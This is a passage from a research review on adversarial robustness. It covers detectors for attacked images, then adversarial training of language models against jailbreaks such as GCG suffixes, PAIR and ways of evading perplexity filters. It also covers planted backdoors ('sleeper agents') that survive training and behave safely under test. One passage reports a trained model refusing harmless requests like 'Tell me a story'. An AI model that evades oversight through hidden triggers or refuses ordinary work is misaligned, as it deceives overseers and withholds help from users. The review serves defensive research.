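The audit doesn't prove the reported results wrong, because the implied classifiers need enormous amounts of computation for every answer and might really be much more robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely because a shortage of data seemed to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation did. Later gains from synthetic images weaken this argument a little, since generating images in effect turns computation into data. But researchers used that computation for training, while the implied classifiers would use theirs only when answering.

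A simpler explanation is that the tests were too weak. Most of the papers used only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and many detectors have since failed against adaptive attackers.

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, but not enough to make the strongest results plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector in the audit implies at least 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, but even without an attack, the most robust published transformer is only 95.76% accurate.

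The same arithmetic applies to RADAR's CIFAR-10 results, where it wrongly flagged 5% of clean images and missed about 1% of adaptive attacks at 16/255. If its classifier misclassified 10% of clean images, these results would imply a classifier with about 84% robust accuracy at 8/255, roughly ten points above the top of the leaderboard. This is another reason to suspect that the attacks used to test RADAR were too weak.

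Some defences come with mathematical proofs of robustness, so weak attacks can't inflate their results. For these defences, classifiers and detectors match the theory closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% proven robust accuracy at 4/255, which implies a detector with 39% at 8/255. The best certified detector had 37%. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

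### Estimating the distance from the scores

If a model's score margin rises and falls with an input's distance to the decision boundary, a defender can compute the margin in one forward pass instead of searching for the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, of any two inputs, the one with the smaller score margin is always closer to the boundary. They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance, some threshold on the score margin perfectly separates inputs within that distance of the boundary from the rest.

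They tested 32 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using FAB to estimate each test image's distance from the decision boundary. In 30 of the models, the rank correlation between score margin and distance was between 0.68 and 0.85 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship). A threshold that caught 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary also flagged 12% to 33% of the images further away.

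The two exceptions, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, came from MMA and DyART. Both methods try to increase each image's minimum perturbation directly, so training a model to increase this distance can leave the score margin a poor estimate of it. Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed this by training a small extra network to predict the distance using the model's internal activity, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

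This method finds clean images that an attacker could easily exploit, rather than attacks themselves. FAB's adversarial examples did have tiny margins. For an 18-layer network trained with PGD, 99% had margins of about 0.06 or less, while the threshold for flagging an image was 11.04. But FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its examples sit almost on the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues left attacks designed to produce larger margins to future work.

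By a rough calculation, a detector with that threshold would also reject about two-thirds of clean images. The 18-layer network has only 36.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, so most clean images are within 8/255 of the boundary.

### Counting the steps of an attack

Another substitute for distance is how hard it is to attack the input again. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, run an iterative attack on each incoming image and count the steps until its label changes. If the label changes unusually quickly, the detector rejects the image. The threshold can be set using clean images alone, for example so that the detector rejects 10% of them.

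How well this works depends on how far past the boundary the original attack went. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Zhao and colleagues' separate estimate of the minimum perturbation averaged 0.385 for clean images and 0.0005 for images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. For images from FGSM, which uses its whole budget in one step, the average was 0.274, not much lower than for clean images. The detector's AUC was 0.998 against Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 0.71 against FGSM.

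Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor FGSM result to the network, which had only 80.3% clean accuracy, so its clean images were easy to attack too. On a second CIFAR-10 network, the AUC against FGSM was 0.90, which supports their explanation. That AUC was still lower than for most of the other attacks, as one would expect if FGSM leaves images further from the boundary.

### A bound on the attacked image's margin

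Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive a limit on the score margin that any successful attack can reach. This limit holds for every attack within the budget, including those designed with the detector in mind.

Suppose a classifier labels a clean picture x "cat" and the attacked version x′ "dog". The margin m is the highest class score minus the second highest. "Cat" therefore outscores "dog" by at least m(x) on the clean picture, and "dog" outscores "cat" by at least m(x′) on the attacked one, so the attack has shifted the difference between these two scores by at least m(x) + m(x′).

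Now suppose that the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L, with both inputs and scores measured in L2. An attack of size ε can then move the scores by at most Lε. The difference between two scores changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, Lε/√2 each, for a total of √2·Lε. This gives

m(x′) ≤ cLε − m(x)

where c is √2 for L2 and 2 for L∞. The defender sees only the incoming image and doesn't know m(x), but a margin can't be negative. A safe rule is therefore to reject every input whose margin is below cLε.

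With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is √2 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.707. If a clean image has a margin of 0.3, every successful attack within the budget has a margin of at most 0.407, so the rule catches all of them. If the clean margin is above 0.707, no attack within the budget can succeed, by the Lipschitz bound on the minimum perturbation.

The rule also rejects every clean input with a margin below 0.707. These include all clean inputs within 0.5 of the boundary and some further away whose scores change more slowly than the bound allows.

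Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. On CIFAR-10, the rule caught every successful attack, as the proof requires. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

Rejecting every image whose certified distance to the boundary is below ε is algebraically the same as their rule, because the certified distance is the margin divided by cL. Yet they present these false positive rates as a large improvement over that method, which rejected 86% of clean images at ε = 0.5. The difference probably comes from how they calculated the certified distance, not from the new bound.

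### Estimated guarantees for ordinary networks

Most networks have no useful Lipschitz bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local value, L′, from a search around each input z. The defender runs an attack of up to ten steps on z, staying within the budget and stopping if the label changes. Call the final point z′, and let m(z′) be the lead there of z's original label, which is negative if the label has changed. The first of their two detectors uses

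L′ = ( m(z) − m(z′) ) / cε

and rejects z if m(z) + m(z′) ≤ cL′ε.

Substituting the estimate into the test turns the right-hand side into m(z) − m(z′), so the condition holds exactly when m(z′) is zero or negative. The detector therefore rejects an input when the defender's own attack can change its label within ε. This is Tramèr's detector with a search radius of ε instead of ε/2 and a short attack instead of an exhaustive search.

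The second detector also looks for a nearby point where the model's margin is as large as possible, and uses the distance to that point. The same algebra shows that it rejects every input that the first one rejects. It can also reject some inputs whose labels the search failed to change, which makes it slightly more sensitive.

The simplified rule explains why these detectors catch so many attacks. Any successful attack within the budget lies within ε of the original image, which the classifier labels differently. The detector can miss the attack only if its search reaches neither that image nor any other point with a different label. On VGG16, an ordinary 16-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, both detectors caught every attack in the main tests. An adaptive attacker who tried to maximise the wrong answer's margin did no better on that network. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of that attacker's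 attempts both fooled the classifier and got past the first detector. For the second detector, the figure was at most 0.9%.

These results are strong but not proofs. The adaptive attacker aimed for a large margin and did not specifically try to make the defender's search fail. Gradient masking has often made short searches look more reliable than they are.

Zhang and colleagues also report the share of successful attacks that were "both rejected and formally certified", which was between 62% and 83% for VGG16 in the main tests. An attack counts as certified if L′ is at least as large as a value that depends on the clean original. Researchers can check this in an experiment because they have the original, but a defender who sees only the incoming image can't use it to tell which live decisions are safe. A more thorough search raised the share to between 87% and 100%, but also rejected up to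 about seven percentage points more clean images.

Only a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole network, as in SortNet, guarantees in advance that the detector will catch every successful attack within the budget.

### How adversarial training reduces false alarms

The detector rejects a clean image when an attack within ε can change its label. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from most images, so the false positive rate should fall without any change to the detector.

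Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a VGG16 with L2 PGD attacks at a budget of 0.5. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the second detector rejected. It also includes results for a network trained on images with added random noise, and for the proven rule on SortNet for comparison.

| L2 budget | Ordinary VGG16 | VGG16 trained with noise | VGG16 trained with PGD | SortNet, proven rule |
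|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 51.5% | 32.2% | 58.5% |

At a budget of 0.5, adversarial training cut false positives from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of successful PGD attacks. With the ordinary network, the detector misses no attacks but rejects nearly all clean inputs, so it is useless at this budget. The drop in false positives is the clearest direct evidence that adversarial training helps a detector, but it comes from one network design, and the adaptive attacks were aimed only at ordinarily trained networks.

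The benefit comes from clean images moving away from the boundary, not from attacks becoming easier to spot. The detector flagged practically every attack on the ordinary network too, but it couldn't distinguish them from clean images.

Detection is harder with L∞ budgets. On the ordinary VGG16, an L∞ version of the second detector rejected 80% of clean images at 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255. At the usual 8/255 it would reject almost all of them, because practically every image has an error within that distance. Zhang and colleagues did not report an L∞ test on an adversarially trained network.

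The search also takes time. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, the two detectors needed about 0.07 and 0.15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image. Both were much faster than randomised smoothing, a certified method that classifies hundreds of noisy copies of each image and took 3.8 seconds per ImageNet image.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A false positive rate of 32.2% is a major improvement on 93.6%, but most services receive far more ordinary inputs than attacks. If a share π of inputs are successful attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

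π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a successful attack within the budget. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector on the adversarially trained VGG16 catches nearly all of them. It also rejects about 32,200 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only about 0.3% of its alarms are real.

With the ordinary network, about 0.1% of alarms are real, so adversarial training makes an alarm roughly three times as likely to be real. Reducing the budget to 0.05 helps more, lowering the false positive rate on the adversarially trained network to 4.0% and raising the share of real alarms to about 2.4%, but the detector's guarantee then no longer covers larger attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

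Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for a second proof of identity at a face-recognition gate, or sending an upload to a human moderator. Asking a third of legitimate users for a password might be tolerable, but paying people to review a third of all uploads usually wouldn't be. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, the reviewers might well miss a real attack.

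The false alarms also aren't spread evenly across users. The same image gets the same result every time, so a user whose pictures lie near the boundary would get repeated refusals, while most others would get none.

### Why larger attacks can pass

Larger perturbations are easier for people and many statistical tests to detect, but they can be harder for a detector based on distance from the decision boundary. A small successful attack has to end close to the boundary, where the detector will find it. A larger one can end deep inside the wrong category's region, where every nearby point has the same wrong label and the classification looks as stable as that of an ordinary clean image.

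In the example with L = 1, the detector rejects images with margins below 0.707, which covers attacks up to 0.5. If an attacker uses a perturbation of 1.5 on an image with a clean margin of 0.2, the bound allows the attacked image a margin of up to √2 × 1.5 − 0.2, or about 1.92. The attack may not reach that margin, but the detector accepts any image with a margin above 0.707. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not guarantee detection of attacks beyond the declared budget.

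Zhao and colleagues observed both patterns in the same MNIST experiment. They made attacks go progressively further past the boundary, which roughly doubled the size of the perturbations. Their step-counting detector missed about 3% of the largest attacks and none of the others. A second detector, which flags images that differ too much from normal digits, missed about 21% of the smallest attacks but none of the largest. Together they caught every attack, but the attacker was trying to get past only the first detector, so someone who took both into account might do better.

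Adversarial training makes it harder to get past a distance detector with a large attack, because the attacker has to use more of the perturbation to reach the boundary. Zhao and colleagues combined their detector with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and limited attacks to an L2 size of 1.6. Without the detector, 72% of the attacks that stopped just past the boundary succeeded, but the detector caught all of these. Attacks that had to go further past the boundary were harder to detect, but their success rate within the limit fell to 21% and then to zero as the required distance grew. With both defences, no more than 3% of attacks succeeded at any setting.

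When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit, attacks could get past both defences, but the changes became visible. In their example, a picture of an aeroplane altered to pass as a cat contains the outline of a cat. This fits the observation that large perturbations against adversarially trained networks often resemble the new category.

A distance detector and a check for large changes can each catch attacks the other misses, but they leave a gap unless the detector's search radius extends to the size at which the other check becomes reliable. In the bird survey, people usually noticed changes of 8/255 but mostly missed those of 2/255. A search radius of 8/255 would leave little gap, but it would cut clean accuracy to 46.5% on Ding and colleagues' PGD-trained network. With a radius of 2/255, the detector would reject far fewer clean images, but an attacker could choose an image almost on the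 boundary and change it by 3/255 or 4/255, which could be enough to get past the detector and still small enough for some people to miss.

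## Adversarially trained language models and the failures that remain

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. In adversarial training, developers attack the model with jailbreaks and train it to refuse the ones that work. This method is easy to adapt from image classifiers, but the measurements used for them are harder to apply to language models.

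### What changes with text

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 3%, but the smallest possible edit to text adds, removes or replaces a token, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, note that image researchers quickly agreed on a fixed limit for the distance between the original and the altered image, while jailbreaks range from gibberish added to a request to human-like persuasion. Many jailbreaks are written from scratch, so there is no original to measure distance from.

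A harmful request also has many right answers, because a model can refuse it in many ways, and a model that complies may do so vaguely, partly or incorrectly. Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded, but judges make mistakes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked their judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successful attacks it reported may have been false positives. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking depended on how success was measured.

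### Training on searched prompts

The most direct way to generate training examples is to search for text that gets the model to comply with a harmful request. The usual method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for each token, tries a sample of them, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to start complying. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used a version for testing that has a 20-token suffix and tries 128 candidates per step.

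In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models on such attacks in rounds. They mostly studied language models adapted for classification tasks, such as spotting spam, because success is easy to define there. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%.

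Searching for adversarial text takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that R2D2, an early method for training chat models on GCG attacks, needed 26 minutes for a single weight update on one A100 graphics processor. Their own method took 3.2 seconds.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues saved this time by attacking embeddings instead of text. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before doing anything else with it. These numbers can change by any small amount, so gradient steps work much as they do on pixels. Their method, called CAT, minimises

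E[ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, ŷ is a harmful answer, and δ is the perturbation to the request's embeddings. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary requests x′ with good answers y′, because a model trained only to refuse could learn to refuse everything.

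One training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a harmful request and converts it to embeddings.
2. With the weights fixed, it takes ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely. The L2 change to each token's embedding can't exceed a limit, which was between 5% and 10% of the average embedding size, depending on the model.
3. It then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights to reduce the loss above.

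Suppose the refusal has a probability of 20% after the attack and the harmful answer has 60%. The first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. If the update changes these probabilities to 70% and 5%, the sum falls to about −2.64. It could keep falling without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to stop training from pushing either term too far.

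The training attacks do not correspond to any real text, but the resulting robustness carried over to text attacks. PAIR, a text attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 10% of the time against the Zephyr model trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the R2D2 version. A variant of CAT made another model, Phi-3-Mini, resist every attack in the main tests. Those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so any one attack could have a true success rate of up to about 7% and still show no successes.

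Fine-tuning without the attacks did not improve robustness, which is good evidence that the attacks themselves matter. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but the p-value implies that they calculated it from only about four models.

Some of the remaining failures occurred on ordinary sentences. The training set contained mostly commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse "Tell me a story" while answering some harmful requests phrased as polite questions. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models, although those models refused far fewer harmless requests.

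More recent work builds on training with embedding attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified transformer to analyse why this training helps models resist text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks with little extra running time.

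### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of its input. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer, g is the rest and δ is the perturbation, training minimises the loss of g(f(x) + δ). Sheshadri and colleagues reason that later layers represent more abstract concepts, so training against attacks there may remove an unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than training against particular wordings.

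They used PGD to push the model towards a harmful answer by perturbing four layers at once, each within its own L2 limit. They then trained the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, a chat model with eight billion parameters. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with attacks on both embeddings and activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
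|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (searched tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined training almost eliminated attacks that use tokens found by search. Most of the remaining successes came from PAIR, which writes readable prompts, and from attackers who could write the start of the model's answer. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, though they said this was relatively difficult.

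### Length as a measure of attack size

Text has no single substitute for the minimum perturbation. Distance in embedding space works during training but is a poor measure for real prompts. Replacing a token usually moves its embedding much further than the training limit allows, and a completely rewritten prompt may have a different number of tokens. The training limit also differs between models.

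For suffix attacks, an attacker's budget can be the number of added tokens. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the training suffixes must be to protect against longer ones. They proved an upper bound on the error of a simplified, one-layer transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M_test altered examples to the prompt, and the model has trained against M_train of them. The part of the bound that depends on these lengths grows in proportion to

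M_test² / M_train⁴ = ( √M_test / M_train )⁴

Doubling the training length therefore offsets a fourfold increase in the attack length. For example, the ratio is the same for a training length of 10 and an attack length of 100 as for a training length of 20 and an attack length of 400. The theorem assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt and limits how far the attacker can change each added example.

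Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of seven or eight billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG attacks, the correlation between attack success and √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training, was above 0.7 for every model. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all their experiments.

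These results support training on short suffixes, but they don't establish the square-root relationship. Other formulas that rise with the attack length and fall with the training length could also fit well. The correlation was weak or absent for several attacks other than GCG, in some cases because training had already reduced their success to almost zero.

The benefit of longer training suffixes varied among attacks that add no suffix. Lengthening the training suffixes from 5 to 20 tokens cut the success rate of the DeepInception attack on Vicuna-7B from 39% to zero. Longer suffixes did not help much against PAIR, whose success rate is given in the table.

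| Training suffix length | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% |
| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% |

Adversarial training more than halved PAIR's success on Qwen, but most of the benefit came from training on the shortest suffixes. The number of added tokens is therefore a useful budget for suffix attacks but of little use for rewritten prompts. Image classifiers have the same problem when attackers switch to a norm that the model did not train on.

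### The attacker's computing

Researchers can compare very different attacks by how much computation each one uses. Howe and colleagues measured this as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. For one spam classifier, an attack using about a millionth of the pretraining computation per example succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

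Attackers could make up for this by using more computation. Across the model sizes tested, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the same success rate by less than doubling its own. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given robustness, although each round took more computation, and they also took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues as models grow, but that extrapolates beyond the largest model they trained adversarially, which had about 12 billion parameters.

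Robustness also depended on where the text was added. Models trained against suffixes resisted some attacks with text inserted 90% of the way through the prompt, and larger models did better. Their robustness did not reliably carry over to text added at the beginning, whatever the model's size.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the average computation per prompt needed for an attack to succeed on half of the harmful requests. This measure resembles a median minimum perturbation, but uses computation instead of distance. The table gives it in trillions of arithmetic operations, for an attacker limited to ten queries per request. "Templates" are prewritten wordings that disguise a request.

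| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never reached half | 31 | 21 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning for safety | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The compute required for GCG grew 20-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Much of this increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters, so the 20-fold figure overstates how much harder the larger model is to fool. The compute required for templates rose less than threefold. An attacker who can choose the method would use whichever needs the least compute, and that minimum hardly depends on GCG.

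The last two rows show that safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. After reinforcement learning, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. This training is not the same as adversarial training, but the results show why testing with one attack isn't enough to establish robustness to others.

Frontier models can still be jailbroken. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Almost all fixed disguises failed, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's responses. Newer versions were not always more robust. The study did not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

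### Human time and the Redwood study

Another substitute for the minimum perturbation is how long it takes a person to find a failure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They built a system meant to continue short stories without injuring any characters. A language model writes the next sentence, and a classifier rejects it if the estimated probability of an injury is too high. The system fails when the classifier accepts a sentence in which a character is injured.

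The researchers first trained the classifier on labelled story excerpts. They then added 1,492 examples that contractors had written to fool it, 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such examples, and 4,904 examples that contractors had made with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements. Every version of the classifier trained on the same total number of excerpts, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

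The table gives the average time contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find a failure, with or without the tool. But contractors with the tool found failures in the trained classifier almost as quickly as contractors without it found them in the original. Search time therefore depends on the attacker's methods, much as a measured minimum perturbation depends on the attack.

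The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten failures from each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the average was lower after training. The worst sampled failure of the original classifier mentioned a character's missing hand, while the worst one after training only implied that a character's father had died.

Ziegler, writing under the username dmz (2022), was later more critical in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text, and severe failures remained. Using the tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The trained classifier gave that sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

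The milder failures may also reflect how contractors searched. They were told to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they tended to write borderline cases. dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifiers learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. The classifiers had only about 300 million parameters, and dmz does not regard the project as proof that better adversarial training would fail.

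### Are the remaining jailbreaks easier to flag?

No published study appears to have compared how often an input filter or text-likelihood score flags successful jailbreaks before and after adversarial training. That comparison would be the most direct way to answer this report's main question for language models. The available studies either test filters without varying the training or evaluate adversarial training without measuring detection.

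A text-likelihood filter looks for improbable wording. Boreiko and colleagues built one from about a trillion tokens of ordinary text by counting how often each token follows another. For each stretch of eight tokens, the filter computes the perplexity:

perplexity = ( product of 1 / P(token | previous token) )^(1/7)

The perplexity is calculated from a product over the seven pairs of neighbouring tokens. If every token had a 1% chance of following the one before, the perplexity would be 100. The filter's threshold was 38,276, which accepts 99.9% of ordinary text, and the filter was effective at rejecting the standard GCG attacks.

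Attackers who took the filter into account did almost as well as those who faced no filter. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate fell from 28% to 24%, and that of random search, a stronger attack, fell from 89% to 82%. Random search's success rate fell much more on Llama-2-7B, from 82% to 63%, than on Llama-3.1-8B, from 97% to 96%. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what adversarial training would do.

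A perplexity filter can miss fluent jailbreaks entirely. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 fluent adversarial prompts, of which 346 succeeded. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The filter's designers had already acknowledged that it would not work on prompts written by people.

Adversarial training plausibly lowers the detection rate for the jailbreaks that remain, because training on searched suffixes removes mostly the gibberish attacks that a likelihood filter catches best. Suppose that before training, 60 gibberish prompts and 40 fluent ones succeed, and the filter catches only the gibberish, for a true positive rate of 60%. If 5 gibberish prompts and 25 fluent ones still succeed after training, the rate falls to 17%. But the number of jailbreaks that get past both the model and the filter falls from 40 to 25, so the system as a whole is safer.

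These numbers are invented, and the opposite could happen. Attackers might need stranger or longer prompts to defeat an adversarially trained model, and a filter might catch more of those. Researchers could test this by running the same attacks on a model before and after adversarial training, then applying the same filter to the successful prompts from both, with its threshold fixed on ordinary prompts.

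Another possibility is to check the model's answers instead of the prompts. Developers can then try to influence what a failure looks like. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, did this with "honeypot" responses, which look harmful to automated judges but contain nothing an attacker could use. Their training discourages both honeypots and genuinely harmful answers, but it discourages the harmful ones more. Part of the loss compares the two:

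loss = −log σ( β · [ s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m ] )

Here s is the average log-probability per token, m is the target lead for the honeypot, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and σ maps any number to a value between zero and one. The loss is small when the model assigns a much higher probability to the honeypot than to the harmful answer.

Simko and colleagues report that this made successful jailbreaks more likely to produce useless answers and reduced the average success rate in most settings. The method is a promising way to make failures less harmful while judges still flag them, but the results don't show that judges get better at catching the useful answers that still get through. The method also makes a judge's count of successes a worse measure of harm, so the researchers used a stronger judge to check whether an answer could help an attacker.

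The Redwood results also suggest that if training removes the obvious failures first, the remaining ones could be less serious but harder to notice. A reviewer can easily recognise an explicit injury but may have to read carefully to notice an implied one.

### Finding rare failures before deployment

As failures become rarer, testers need more samples to find one. If a model fails on one in N ordinary inputs, a tester needs N random samples on average to see a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in N, the tester needs about 3N samples with no failures, which is 150,000 samples for a rate of one in 50,000 and three million for one in a million.

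Ziegler and colleagues labelled 100,033 new story excerpts and still found too few failures to distinguish their four classifiers. Of these excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and each classifier missed either two or three of them. If that gap reflected a real difference in failure rates, they would need roughly 96,000 injurious excerpts to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At the same share of injuries, that means labelling almost four million excerpts.

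Deliberate attacks find failures much faster, but they don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. In the Redwood study, adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, while the number of failures on random text stayed about the same. A developer who keeps the same testing budget after training would therefore find fewer failures, and could easily mistakenly conclude that the model was safer.

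Howe and colleagues' results imply a similar problem for automated testing, because successfully attacking an adversarially trained model takes more computation. Testers therefore need to increase their effort as the model improves and try kinds of attack that the training did not include.

### Planted failures

Random testing is least useful for failures that occur only after a particular signal. Researchers study such failures by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in their work on "sleeper agents" that backdoors could survive adversarial training. In some cases, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present.

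This is the clearest example of adversarial training making a remaining failure harder to detect, but the researchers planted the failure on purpose. Their result shows that adversarial training may not remove an existing hidden behaviour. It leaves open whether ordinary training produces such behaviour, and whether a naturally occurring one would be equally persistent. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they know its trigger and can check whether it is really gone.

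Later work suggests that the outcome depends on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five language models that other researchers had prepared. They compared DPO, a standard method that trains a model to prefer good answers over bad ones, with DPO combined with latent attacks. Both methods used general examples of harmful text but not the triggers. A separate model scored the answers given when the trigger was present, with higher scores for safer answers.

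For one of the five models, the score was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with latent attacks. Adding latent attacks greatly improved the scores for all five, with little or no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. DPO alone made one backdoor slightly stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training solves the sleeper agent problem, but they tested different models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters. They also knew roughly what kind of behaviour to look for, which a developer who suspects a hidden failure may not.

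*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied how later fine-tuning affects backdoors planted in agents, which are language models that can take actions. Depending on the case, the backdoor disappeared, partly survived, persisted or changed form. Some agents stopped carrying out the harmful action but still recognised the trigger, so a test that checks only for the action can miss what remains of the backdoor.
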